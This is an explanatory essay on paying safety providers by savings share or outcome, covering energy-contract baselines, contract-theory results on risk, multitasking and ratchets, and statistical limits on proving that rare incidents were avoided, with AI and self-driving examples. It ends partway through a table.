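# Contracting for savings from safety measures whose benefits are hard to measure

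## How a contract pays for savings, and what it has to measure

In a savings-share contract, also called gainsharing or share-in-savings, a client pays a provider a percentage of the money that the provider's work saves. Companies and public bodies have used these contracts to cut energy bills and purchasing costs. In the basic version, the provider pays for the project up front and earns nothing unless it saves money. Savings-share contracts are a type of outcome-linked contract, in which payment depends on results rather than on hours, inputs or tasks performed.

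A client that buys safety work, whether on boilers or AI systems, has good reason to like paying for savings, because it wants fewer incidents rather than hours of effort. This is difficult to do because the client has to put a figure on the money saved, and the savings from safety are losses that never occurred.

The payment rule fits on one line:

payment = share × (baseline − actual cost)

The baseline is the agreed estimate of what the client would have spent or lost without the provider's work. If the baseline is $1.0 million and the actual cost is $0.8 million, the saving is $200,000, and a provider with a 50% share of the saving earns $100,000.

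Now suppose that the client's output fell by 10% during the year. A factory that makes less also uses less, whoever manages its supplies, so the parties cut the baseline to $0.9 million. The actual cost is still $0.8 million, and the provider earns $50,000. It earns less for the same work because the parties now estimate that more of the fall in spending would have happened anyway.

The parties could dispute that estimate, because the cut to $0.9 million assumes that costs move in proportion to output. If half of the costs were fixed, a 10% fall in output would lower the baseline by only 5%, and the provider would earn $75,000. Small changes in the baseline cause proportionally larger changes in the payment because the payment depends on the difference between two large numbers. In the original example, a 1% error in the baseline changes the payment by 5%. If the provider had saved only 5%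 of the baseline instead of 20%, the same error would change its payment by 20%.

### Baseline, adjustments and attribution

Before work starts, the parties have to agree on the baseline and on adjustments for events that neither of them controls. They also need a rule for attribution, or how much of a change the provider caused. Energy contracts have the most developed rules for baselines and adjustments. The Department of Energy's *FEMP M&V Guidelines 5.0* (2024), which US federal agencies use for "measurement and verification", calculates savings as baseline energy minus energy used afterwards, plus or minus adjustments. The same formula appears in *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) from the Efficiency Valuation Organization, which publishes an international protocol for measurement and verification. Both documents start from the premise that savings can't be measured directly,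 because a saving is an absence of consumption.

In the early days of the industry, the parties mostly compared utility bills from before and after the work. According to the Department of Energy, this worked well enough in the short term but caused problems at sites where energy use varied. Construction, demolition, changes in occupancy and the weather all affect a bill. EVO's *M&V Focus Issue #2* (2018) gives the weather as the most obvious reason not to compare bills without adjusting them.

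Routine adjustments account for things the parties expect to vary, such as weather or production volume. The parties fit a model to data from the baseline period, for example the power an old chiller drew at each outdoor temperature. They then feed this year's temperatures into the model to estimate what the old chiller would have used. The fall in output in the example above calls for a routine adjustment.

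Non-routine adjustments cover changes in factors the parties expected to stay constant, such as floor area or the number of occupants. The Department of Energy gives the example of a ventilation system that draws in outside air according to how many people are in a room. If the client moves more staff into the building, energy use rises and the savings seem to shrink, although the equipment works as promised. The guidelines advise the parties to list such factors in advance, along with the threshold that triggers an adjustment for each.

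The baseline also has to be right the first time, because nobody can measure the old equipment once the provider has replaced it. EVO recommends a baseline period that ends just before the client commits to the project and covers a full operating cycle, from the highest consumption to the lowest. Similarly, the statute on federal share-in-savings contracts, in OpenJurist's *41 USC 266a*, requires each contract to include a "quantifiable baseline" and a senior official to find in writing, before work begins, that the terms are quantifiable.

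Attribution is harder to standardise. In *Commercial Use of Share-in-Savings Contracting* (2003), the General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of the US Congress, looked at how four commercial clients handled it.

| Client and provider | Baseline | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Alliant/Cogenex | Metered energy use before the new equipment, adjusted for changes such as operating hours | A portion of the savings and nothing else |
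| Harley-Davidson; Henkel | Chemical costs in 1998 or the last price paid, whichever is higher, taken from paid invoices | Half of the savings it causes, once it has met a savings commitment |
| Best Buy; Accenture | The previous 12 months' sales, costs and margins, carried forward by existing trends and inflation | A reduced consulting fee plus 20% of the earnings growth it causes, up to a cap |
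| Texas Online Authority; BearingPoint | None needed, because the service was new | 90% of user fees until it recovers its initial costs, then 50% |

MIT had the easiest case because its equipment was metered and few things could disturb the readings. Best Buy's profits could rise for many reasons, so the parties agreed on a rule. If sales of audio equipment had been growing by 8% a year, they built 8% growth into the baseline, and once Accenture's recommendations were in place, they credited any improvement beyond the baseline to them. A joint team calculated the figure each month. The rule is a workable way to divide money, but it doesn't establish what Accenture caused. If a competitor had collapsed, Best Buy could also have risen above its trend, and Accenture would have been credited unless the team adjusted for it. Harley-Davidson's "whichever is higher" clause is also a matter of negotiation,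 and it tilts the calculation towards larger savings.

GAO chose these four contracts because both sides considered them successful. They are evidence that parties can agree on a baseline, but they can't be used to estimate how often parties fail to agree. Officials told GAO that federal agencies had difficulty measuring their baseline costs. GAO also heard that the parties may blame each other when savings are lower than expected, and that some clients want to renegotiate when savings are so large that the provider's share looks like a windfall.

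### Savings that an outsider can check

Hard savings reduce a bill that someone can produce, such as the invoices at Harley-Davidson, while soft savings free time or lower risk without visibly changing spending. A new computer system that saves each employee twenty minutes a day yields soft savings, because the payroll stays the same unless the client employs fewer people or gets more work done. GAO noted that savings in information technology can be difficult to isolate when one new task replaces several old ones, and that the data for a baseline may not exist.

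Soft savings may be large. *Innovative Chemical Supply Contracts* (Bierma and Waterstraat, 1997) cites a US car maker's estimate that the hidden costs of chemicals were five to seven times their purchase price. Some of these costs are invoiced, such as waste disposal fees, while others, such as liability, are losses that may never occur. The Chemical Strategies Partnership, which promotes better management of industrial chemicals, lists fewer accidents among the "not-so-quantifiable benefits" in its Environmental Expert directory entry, *The Chemical Strategies Partnership (CSP)*.

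A result is observable if the client and the provider can both see it, and verifiable if they can prove it to an outsider, such as an auditor or a court. A plant manager and a safety contractor may both know that the plant has become safer, from the way people work and the near misses that no longer happen, but lack evidence that would persuade a judge. If their contract pays for "improved safety" and the manager later denies the improvement, the contractor has no remedy.

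Verifiable results matter most when the client can't watch the work, because of moral hazard, the temptation to take less care when nobody can observe effort. Social Science Space, in an account of the economist Bengt Holmström's work, explains that an employer who could monitor an employee perfectly would reward work and punish shirking, but without such monitoring the employer can often base rewards only on the outcome. A savings-share contract does the same with a provider by basing its pay on the savings.

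The client can also slacken. If its staff leave the loading doors open all winter, the heating bill rises, and a provider paid 50% of the savings bears half the loss. This problem is called double moral hazard when the result depends on hidden effort by both parties. Accenture, whose pay depended on whether Best Buy followed its advice, took the sensible precaution of insisting that Best Buy's chief executive, chief operating officer and chief financial officer take an active part in the project.

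### Fixed fees, and a confusing name

A fixed-fee contract rewards savings without anyone having to calculate them. The client pays a set sum per month or per unit of output, and the provider keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Suppose the client in the first example hands the whole job to the provider for $0.9 million a year. If the provider does it for $0.8 million, it keeps $100,000, as before. If it then saves another $50,000, it keeps all of that, instead of the $25,000 it would get from a 50% share.

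The parties still need a rough idea of past spending when they negotiate or renew the fee, but they don't have to reconstruct a hypothetical bill every year. A fee per unit also adjusts for changes in output, since a 10% fall in production cuts the fee by 10%. Trellis' *Chemical Crossroads* gives the example of a fee per 100 car doors painted. Under such a fee, paint is a cost to the supplier, so it wants to use less paint rather than sell more.

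Bierma and Waterstraat, who studied chemical supply programmes in vehicle and engine plants, call those programmes "Shared Savings", but the typical payment is a fixed fee. Their final report on a grant from the US Environmental Protection Agency, *P2 Incentive Contracts Enhancing Diffusion of P2 Technologies*, lists a fixed fee per month or per unit of production among the programmes' common features. They use "gainsharing" for a separate arrangement covering costs that stay with the client, such as hazardous waste disposal. The fixed-fee part of these programmes did not require anyone to calculate savings, so the name "Shared Savings" can mislead readers into taking the programmes' success as proof that companies can calculate savings and divide them.

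Under a fixed fee, a provider can also save money by doing the job badly. Bierma and Waterstraat describe a supplier that treats boiler water with cheaper chemicals and leaves the client with corroded pipes. They suggest linking the supplier's pay to the annual amount of corrosion. Corrosion is then a proxy measure, which the client can track and base pay on in place of the outcome it wants, a boiler that lasts. The client still has to measure quality, though not savings.

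The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting*, an executive order President Trump issued on April 30, 2026, makes fixed-price contracts "with performance-based considerations" the default for US federal agencies. Agencies may still use other types if they justify the choice in writing, according to Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Government's Default* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *Bring back share-in-savings contracting* (2025) calls for a return to contracts of that type. George Mason University's *Here's an idea for DOGE* (2025) makes a similar case but acknowledges that agencies never broadly adopted them.

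### When the saving is an incident that did not happen

For safety work, the baseline is the expected loss, which is the frequency of incidents multiplied by the cost of each. Suppose an incident costs $5 million and, without safety work, the client has a 20% chance of one each year and never has more than one. The expected loss is $1 million a year. The provider's measures reduce the chance to 16% and the expected loss to $800,000. On paper, the saving is $200,000 and the payment is $100,000, as in the first example.

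The $0.8 million is an average, though, and in any given year the client loses either nothing or $5 million. If the parties put the actual loss into the formula, the provider earns $500,000 in a quiet year and owes the client $2 million in a year with an incident. Over many years the payments average out to the right amounts, $100,000 a year for the effective provider and zero for one that does nothing. Few firms would accept a 16% chance of owing $2 million in return for an average gain of $100,000, so the parties might drop the penalty and have the client pay only in quiet years. The effective provider then earns $420,000 a year on average, only $20,000 more than the one that does nothing.

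The parties could instead pay on the expected losses themselves, $1.0 million less $0.8 million. Both terms of the formula would then be estimates, whereas in an energy contract a meter can supply the second term and only the baseline is hypothetical. Someone would have to show that the chance of an incident has fallen from 20% to 16%, or from one incident every five years to about one every six. The evidence would have to come from a long record of incidents or from a model of the hazard, and a provider whose pay depends on a model has an interest in what goes into it. EVO's principles call for conservative estimates wherever the parties rely on judgement, to avoid overstating savings. For a rare incident, the most conservative estimate that fits the record may well be zero savings.

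Adjustments and attribution get harder too. If a company opens its AI system to ten times as many users halfway through a contract, its exposure to harm changes, and earlier measurements don't show by how much. If the company's engineers fix a fault in the same month that the provider installs a monitoring tool, a year without incidents doesn't show who deserves the credit.

Some safety work reduces frequent, small errors rather than rare events. A system that makes 2,000 errors a year, each costing $500 to correct, also has an expected loss of $1.0 million. If a provider reduces the count to 1,600, the saving is again $200,000, and a single year's records would show the drop. Both cases involve avoided incidents, meaning incidents that would have happened without the safety measure but did not. The open question is whether the difficulty of measuring them rules out outcome-linked contracts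 for AI safety work in general, or only contracts that pay for the absence of rare and costly events.

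## What contract theory predicts when savings are hard to measure

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party should pay another whose work it can't fully observe. Its standard model of moral hazard gives an exact formula for the provider's share, which shows how quickly that share should shrink as savings become harder to measure. The model also implies that measurement error alone does no harm if the provider is indifferent to risk and rich enough to bear its losses, though contracts with such a provider can still fail for other reasons.

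### The best share for a provider that dislikes risk

Suppose the provider puts in effort e, which saves the client e dollars and costs the provider c × e²/2. The cost grows faster than the savings because the provider makes the easiest savings first. Nobody else can see e, only the measured savings, which equal e plus random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The noise comes from luck, weather and errors in the baseline. The client pays the provider a fixed sum plus a share s of the measured savings. The fixed sum divides the gains between the parties but doesn't affect effort.

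An extra dollar of savings earns the provider s and costs it c × e, so it stops when the two are equal:

e = s / c

A share of 100% would therefore produce savings of 1/c. This is the ideal amount, because the last dollar saved costs exactly a dollar of effort. But a larger share makes the provider's income depend more on luck. A provider that dislikes risk values an uncertain income below its average, and in the model the difference is r × s² × σ²/2, where r is the provider's risk aversion. The client bears this cost, because it must offer enough for the provider to sign.

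The total surplus is the savings minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk:

surplus = s/c − s²/(2c) − r × s² × σ²/2

The share that makes this as large as possible is

s = 1 / (1 + r × c × σ²)

and the surplus at that share is s/(2c). Without noise the surplus would be 1/(2c), so the best share is also the fraction of the ideal surplus that the parties can achieve. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the same formula for the share.

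Suppose the ideal effort saves $200,000 a year and costs the provider $100,000, leaving a surplus of $100,000. The outcome then depends on r × c × σ².

| | r × c × σ² = 0.25 | r × c × σ² = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best share | 80% | 10% |
| Savings | $160,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of effort | $64,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of risk | $16,000 | $9,000 |
| Surplus | $80,000 | $10,000 |

If the provider and the work are the same in both columns, the standard deviation of the noise is six times as large in the second. In that case, a conventional 50% share would leave the parties $150,000 worse off than if they had never signed. The provider would save $100,000 with effort that costs $25,000, but the cost of risk would be $225,000.

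Rare incidents make annual losses very noisy. A client with a 16% chance of a $5 million incident each year has an annual loss with a standard deviation of about $1.8 million. That is nine times the $200,000 that the provider in the earlier example saved by reducing the chance from 20%. The formula can't give an exact share here because it assumes the noise follows a bell curve, and this loss is either zero or $5 million. It is still clear enough that a small provider should bear very little of such a loss.

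The model also assumes that the client pays a constant percentage, and a good reason to do so is that the provider then earns the same share of any further savings, however much it has already saved. By contrast, Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. If she is far behind near the end of the month, or has already reached the target, she may push sales into the next month. Likewise, a safety provider that earned a bonus for keeping errors below 1,600 a year would have little reason to prevent more errors that year once the count reached 1,600.

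If the provider doesn't mind risk, r is zero and the best share is 100%, however noisy the measurements are. Good and bad luck cancel out on average, and the provider puts in the ideal effort because it keeps every dollar it saves. Holmström compares this arrangement to renting the business to the provider. A fixed-fee contract has much the same effect on the costs it covers. A large company with hundreds of similar contracts may be nearly risk-neutral, since bad luck at one site offsets good luck at another. Noise is therefore a much stronger objection to savings-share contracts with small providers than with large ones.

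### Using more evidence than the savings

Parties that face a lot of noise can look for other evidence of the provider's effort. Under the informativeness principle, which Holmström and the economist Steven Shavell each published in 1979, an additional signal improves the contract if and only if it carries information about what the provider did, given the signals the parties already have.

Even a very noisy signal can therefore be worth using. Suppose the parties in the second column above find a second way to measure the savings, with an independent error of the same size. Averaging the two measurements halves the variance, so r × c × σ² falls from 9 to 4.5. The best share rises from 10% to 18%, and the surplus rises by the same proportion.

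The principle also identifies information that a contract should leave out. Holmström's example is burglary insurance, where the customer's precautions affect the chance of a break-in but not how much the burglars take. The customer should pay a fixed deductible after a break-in and the insurer should cover the rest, because the size of the loss provides no further information about the precautions. For the same reason, a provider whose work affects only the chance of an incident should pay the same penalty after a $5 million incident as after a $50 million one. A savings-share contract based on actual losses gets this wrong, because it makes the provider's pay depend on luck in the size of an incident as well as in whether one happens.

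Pay should also depend on how strong the evidence of effort is. In the model, the best contract raises pay above a flat amount when the result is more likely under high effort than low effort, and lowers it when the result is less likely. If the provider's work cuts the chance of an incident from 20% to 16%, an incident is only 1.25 times as likely without the work as with it, so it is weak evidence of low effort. A year without an incident is even weaker evidence of high effort, since its probability is 84% with the work and 80% without. Inspection records or tests with planted faults could reveal much more about effort than either result.

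If a client has similar sites that the provider doesn't serve, changes at those sites also show how much of the result came from outside conditions. Late evidence is useful too, which is a reason to hold back some of the pay until it arrives. But Holmström warns that filtering out luck can distort other decisions. For instance, an oil executive whose pay doesn't depend on oil prices has less reason to consider them when investing.

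### Effort moves to whatever the client measures

So far the provider has had only one task. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when it has several and the client can measure only some of them. Their example is the dispute over paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

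Consider a provider that cuts a client's supply costs and also keeps the plant safe. The client can measure the supply savings perfectly and can't measure safety at all. The provider does some safety work without extra pay, but the more time it spends on supplies, the more costly it finds safety work. In this case Holmström and Milgrom's formula for the best share reduces to

share = value of an extra dollar saved − value of the safety work it displaces

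If each extra dollar saved displaces safety work worth 50 cents, the best share is 50%, even with noise-free measurements. If it displaces safety work worth $1.20, the formula gives a negative share, and the client should not reward the savings.

Holmström and Milgrom also prove a stronger result for a contractor renovating a house. The contractor can divide its time freely between finishing on schedule, which the owner can measure, and taking care, which the owner can't. A job done without any care is worth nothing. The best contract then pays a fixed amount with no reward for speed, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. If the owner rewarded speed at all, the contractor would spend all its time on it. With fixed pay, the contractor has no reason to prefer either task, so it is willing to divide its time as the owner asks. This may explain why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing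 on time, while commercial construction contracts, whose buyers are better able to specify and monitor quality, often do.

The proof depends on the contractor doing a reasonable amount of work for fixed pay, because people enjoy some work or at least don't mind it. If a safety provider would do no work without a bonus, a client offering only fixed pay would get nothing for it. A client that relies on this result therefore needs some other reason to expect effort, such as professional pride or supervision.

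A related problem arises when the provider can raise the measure without creating anything of value. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) showed that contracts based on something other than the client's true objective generally fail to produce ideal effort, even from a risk-neutral provider. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) treats distortion and risk as separate properties of a measure, so a precise measure can still be a poor basis for pay.

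Holmström gives a simple version in which the measure is the sum of genuine work and worthless manipulation. Suppose that both cost the provider the same and that the ideal amount of genuine work again saves $200,000 at a cost of $100,000. With a 100% share, the provider produces $200,000 of genuine savings and $200,000 of fake ones. Each costs the provider $100,000, so the total cost equals the genuine savings and no surplus is left. The best share is 50%, which yields half of the ideal surplus. If the measure is a count of reported accidents, manipulation may only require leaving accidents unreported.

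Holmström cites cases of both problems. Wells Fargo branch managers, under pressure to sell more products, opened accounts without customers' knowledge. The accounts brought in an estimated $2.6 million, but the bank paid $185 million in penalties and badly damaged its reputation. He also suggests that BP's push for measurable results in oil exploration was probably one cause of its spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Successful exploration was easy to count, and a slight delay in repairing a backup system appeared to carry little risk. Many explanations have been proposed for the spill, so it is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as confirmation.

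The remedy is low-powered pay, which depends little or not at all on measured results. A fixed-fee contract can look low-powered because the fee doesn't vary with the client's incidents, but it gives the provider a strong incentive to cut its own costs, for example by employing fewer inspectors. Holmström and Milgrom's fixed wage is closest to a salary or a contract that reimburses costs. They note that other economists have used concern for quality to explain why buyers sometimes agree to pay a supplier's costs plus a margin.

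Clients can also separate the tasks. Holmström and Milgrom find that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A company could pay one provider for each reduction in an AI system's routine errors and employ a separate salaried team to prevent rare, serious failures. Neither would gain by neglecting its own work for the other's. This works only if the tasks can be separated, and the first provider would still need rules against fixing routine errors in ways that made serious failures more likely.

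Some evidence from sales forces fits the theory. The marketing researchers Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein found that firms in the electronic components industry were more likely to employ their own salespeople, rather than use independent representatives, when they considered individual sales hard to measure. The representatives were paid by commission, while the employees had fixed wages and could not sell other manufacturers' products. If safety work follows the same pattern, clients will tend to have their own employees do the parts they can't measure.

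### Baselines that the parties can influence

The formula for the best share assumes that neither party controls the noise, but the parties negotiate the baseline and often supply its data. Under a 50% share, every dollar added to the baseline moves 50 cents from the client to the provider without any work. The provider therefore wants a high baseline and the client wants a low one, although the client's managers may also inflate it if they expect credit for large savings. Time spent arguing over the baseline is a form of manipulation, and Holmström and Milgrom note that manipulation can lower the best share exactly as noise does.

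Holmström ran into this problem in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. Headquarters sent him to collect data from its factories for a model that would help allocate investment. The factories wanted to know which numbers would get their plans funded. He came to doubt the data and recommended abandoning the project.

Parties that agree on the starting figure still dispute how to project it forward. *Five common pitfalls in commercial ACO shared risk arrangements* (2016), by the consultancy Milliman, describes this problem in US health care. An accountable care organisation (ACO) is a group of health-care providers that can earn a share of the savings if its patients cost an insurer less than a target. Insurers often project the target from general market trends. An ACO that has charged less than its competitors may need a larger price increase than the market average, and would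 then seem to have overspent even if it is efficient. Milliman advises ACOs to insist on agreeing the trend and on the right to audit the insurer's data and calculations.

Many of these contracts also pay nothing for small savings, so that the client doesn't pay for luck. According to Milliman's analysis, a 2% threshold for a group of 25,000 members may reduce the ACO's chance of payment by 30% to 40%. If the contract pays only for savings above the threshold, an ACO that saves 3% receives a third of what it would earn without the threshold. The threshold protects the client from noise but weakens the provider's incentive, much as a lower share does.

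If the client resets the baseline after each success, this year's savings become next year's minimum, so the provider has less reason to make them. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Milliman illustrates it with an ACO that holds cost growth to 5% a year when costs would otherwise have grown by 7%. The insurer pays the ACO half of the savings but sets each year's target by adding 7% to the previous year's actual cost. The dollar figures below are per member per month.

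| Year | Actual cost | Target | Cost without the ACO | True saving | ACO's payment | Payment as share of true saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $525 | $535 | $535 | $10 | $5.00 | 50% |
| 2 | $551 | $562 | $572 | $21 | $5.38 | 25% |
| 3 | $579 | $590 | $613 | $34 | $5.59 | 17% |
| 4 | $608 | $619 | $655 | $48 | $5.62 | 12% |
| 5 | $638 | $650 | $701 | $63 | $5.93 | 9% |

Over the five years, the nominal 50% share is worth about 16%. The figures are hypothetical and assume the 7% trend is right, but the mechanism applies to any contract with annual resets. A permanent saving of $1 a year earns the provider 50 cents in the first year and nothing afterwards. If the contract also charges for overspending, a temporary saving can earn nothing, because the provider loses its 50 cents when costs return to normal.

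The client could promise to keep the same baseline for several years, adjusting it only for outside events. But it will be tempted to break that promise when the provider does well, and a baseline that never changes also has drawbacks. In the model in *Shared-Savings Contracts for Indirect Materials in Supply Chains* (Corbett and DeCroix, 2001), a fall in one party's costs can reduce profits under an existing contract. The parties can always renegotiate, and may need to do so to benefit from the lower cost. The client has to be free to respond to new conditions without using that freedom to take back the provider's gains.

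Repeated dealing gives a client one reason to keep its promises, because cheating its provider saves money once but may lose a valuable relationship. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) uses this idea to explain bonuses that rest on judgement and that no court could enforce. Suppose a good relationship is worth $50,000 a year more to the client than its best alternative. At an interest rate of 10%, that advantage is worth $500,000 today. The provider can therefore trust the client to pay a discretionary bonus of $300,000, but not one of $600,000.

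Informal promises to reward good work could suit safety work whose results the parties can observe but a court can't verify. Better objective measures can strengthen these promises by making the relationship more valuable, so that the client has more to lose by cheating. They can also weaken the promises by making it easier for a client that has cheated to fall back on a contract with a formula. Rare incidents make such promises harder to use, because the parties still need something to judge. A client that sees neither incidents nor any other sign of quality for ten years can't reward good work, even if it is perfectly honest.

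### When the client's effort matters too

Savings often depend on both parties. Corbett and DeCroix studied indirect materials such as solvents and office supplies, where the quantity a firm needs is only loosely related to its output. The buyer wants to use less and the supplier earns more by selling more, but both can work to reduce consumption. *Optimal shared-savings contracts in supply chains* (Corbett, DeCroix and Ha, 2005) analysed the same setting as a problem of double moral hazard.

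In a simple extension of the first model, the client and the provider can each save $200,000 at a cost of $100,000, with costs that rise as before. The ideal surplus is now $200,000. Each party would put in the ideal effort only if it kept 100% of the extra savings, but the two shares have to add up to 100%. With an equal split, each saves $100,000 at a cost of $25,000, and the surplus is $150,000. That is a quarter less than the ideal, even with perfect measurement and no aversion to risk. If the provider kept all the savings, the client would stop trying and the surplus would fall to $100,000.

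Paying a constant share is still a reasonable choice here. *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) judges contracts by the payoff they guarantee when the designer doesn't fully know what the parties can do. If both parties are risk-neutral and can bear losses, the best contracts by this measure leave the provider with a constant share in exchange for a fixed fee. But *Linear contracts and the double moral-hazard* (Kim and Wang, 1998) finds that the best contract with a risk-averse provider is not a constant share, and that the provider's pay should depend less on results than it would if only the provider's effort mattered.

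Corbett and DeCroix's main finding is that savings-share contracts can always raise the parties' combined profits but need not reduce consumption, which matters to clients that care about more than money. For example, a client that gives away half of each saving may make less effort of its own to reduce consumption. A safety contract could similarly leave both parties richer without reducing incidents, particularly if outsiders suffer part of the harm.

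Information security is a closer analogy to AI safety than solvents are. Lee, Geng and Raghunathan (2013), in *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard*, modelled companies that hire an outside firm to protect their systems. The usual contract requires the security firm to refund some money after a breach. A refund that covers the whole loss gives the client no financial reason to be careful with its passwords, while one that covers half means that neither party bears the full cost of its own carelessness. Lee and colleagues prove that no such refund can get both parties to put in the ideal effort. Adding a further cost or a payment to an outsider after a breach doesn't solve the problem either.

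Their solution is a single contract between the security firm and two or more clients that sets payments for every combination of breaches among the clients. In the model, this leads everyone to put in the ideal effort. Such a contract would be harder to arrange in practice, because several companies, perhaps competitors, would have to sign it, know about their own breaches and reveal them to each other. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) points out that neither the client nor the security firm perfectly observes whether a breach has happened, and that finding out often takes specialised effort. A contract that penalises the security firm for breaches may therefore discourage it from looking for them.

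### Penalties that the provider can't pay

In principle, severe penalties can make up for incidents being rare. Holmström describes a result by James Mirrlees in which the client pays a fixed amount unless the outcome is extremely bad, and then imposes a huge penalty. As the threshold becomes more lenient and the penalty harsher, the contract can come arbitrarily close to the ideal. The result requires unlimited penalties and outcomes so bad that they are overwhelming evidence of slacking, and Holmström calls it extremely unrealistic.

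Real providers can lose only what they have. Suppose that taking care costs a provider $1 million and lowers the chance of an incident by 5 percentage points, from 10% to 5%. Under a contract with a penalty P for an incident, care saves the provider 0.05 × P on average. It is worthwhile only if

0.05 × P ≥ $1 million, so P ≥ $20 million

A provider with $5 million can't pay that. It can lose at most $5 million, however large the penalty in the contract, so care is worth only $250,000 to it and it will skip the care to save $1 million. If an incident would cost the client $100 million, care would be worth $5 million a year, five times what it costs, but the provider still won't take it under this contract. This result doesn't depend on risk aversion or on doubt about whether an incident took place.

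The client could offer a reward instead. A bonus of $20 million for each year without an incident gives the provider the same incentive, and the client could ask for the provider's $5 million up front. If the provider takes care, the client has a 95% chance of paying the bonus, which comes to $19 million on average, or $14 million after the up-front payment. The provider's work costs only $1 million, but the client pays $14 million for it, so the contract is worthwhile to the client only if an incident costs more than $280 million.

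A much cheaper solution is to use additional signals, such as inspections, so that the contract pays for care rather than for avoided incidents. If an inspection could always establish whether the provider had taken care, a penalty of slightly more than $1 million for neglect would be enough. If inspections caught neglect half of the time and never accused a careful provider, the penalty would need to be slightly more than $2 million, which the provider could still afford.

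Another remedy is to have the provider own the asset whose value its work affects. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, this asset could be a machine or the goodwill of customers, and nobody can value it accurately. If the provider owns the asset, it bears any change in value, so the parties don't need to measure that change. A boiler-water supplier that owned the boilers, for example, would pay for corroded pipes and so have less reason to use cheap chemicals. In fast-food chains, incentives can change greatly with ownership. Franchisees, who run their own restaurants, pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit.

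Ownership by the provider works best when the provider can tolerate risk, the asset's value is fairly stable and the client can measure the rest of the provider's work. Liability for rare incidents is very unstable. A provider with $5 million can take on only the first $5 million of a loss, so the client must keep or insure the rest. If the client insures all of the rest, it has less reason to be careful, so the insurer will want it to pay a deductible. The insurer will also need its own evidence that the provider is taking care.

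## How much data it takes to show that incidents were avoided

A contract that pays for fewer incidents has to distinguish a provider that prevented some from one that was lucky. How often it gets this wrong depends mainly on how many incidents would have happened anyway. Statisticians usually model such counts with the Poisson distribution, which assumes that incidents happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate. If the average is m a year, the chance of exactly k incidents in a year is

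P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Suppose a client averages four incidents a year, an effective safety measure would halve that, and the client pays the provider for any year with two or fewer. If the measure is useless, the average stays at four, but there is still a 24% chance of two or fewer incidents, in which case the client pays for nothing. If the measure is effective, the average falls to two and the chance of two or fewer incidents is 68%, so the provider goes unpaid in 32% of years.

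Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, the parties have to count for longer.

| Length of count | Most incidents for which the contract pays | Chance of paying for a useless measure | Chance of not paying for an effective one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 24% | 32% |
| 3 years | 8 | 16% | 15% |
| 6 years | 17 | 9% | 6% |
| 9 years | 25 | 3% | 4% |

The chance of each kind of mistake falls below 5% after nine years, in which the client would have expected 36 incidents without the measure. The test depends on this expected number rather than on the time, so a client that normally has 36 incidents a year needs only one year. The reduction is even easier to show in the earlier example of a system whose errors fall from 2,000 a year to 1,600. If the contract pays out when there are 1,800 or fewer errors in a year, each kind of mistake has a chance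 of less than one in 100,000, provided the errors are independent.

### Rare incidents and the rule of three

Now suppose that incidents happen at a rate of 0.1 a year and that a good measure halves this. The probability of a year without incidents is 90% without the measure and 95% with it. A client that pays for each incident-free year would therefore pay a useless provider nine years out of ten. If the client initially gives the measure a 50% chance of working, one incident-free year should raise that to 51%, and ten in a row to only 62%. Getting both errors below 5% again takes 36 expected incidents, or 360 years at 0.1 a year.

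The parties might settle for showing that the new rate is low, without comparing it with the old one. If the true rate is r per year, the chance of n years without an incident is about e^(−rn). The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a record satisfies

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = 3.0 and r = 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the incident rate after n periods without an incident is about 3/n. To show that a rate is below 0.05 a year, a client therefore needs 60 incident-free system-years, which could be one system for 60 years or 60 systems for one year. Even a system with a true rate of 0.025, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 60 system-years without an incident. To have an even chance, it needs a true rate of about one incident in 87 years.

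*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no serious complications. In the series of operations it covered, no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon damaged a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on this risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, because some of the series were so small.

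A savings formula can mislead the parties if they use an upper bound in it as an estimate of the risk. After ten clean years the bound is 0.3 incidents a year, three times the original rate of 0.1, so the formula would make it look as if the measure had tripled the risk. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that upper bounds chosen out of caution can backfire in later decisions, and that it is better to use everything known about the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the use of the rule of three to compare interventions. If two providers were equally good but one had 100 clean site-years and the other had 10, the second would have a bound ten times as high.

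### The mileage needed to test self-driving cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing that self-driving cars do no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

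The required mileage is much lower for more frequent events, and much higher if the goal is to show that the cars are better than human drivers. The table gives rates for human drivers per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
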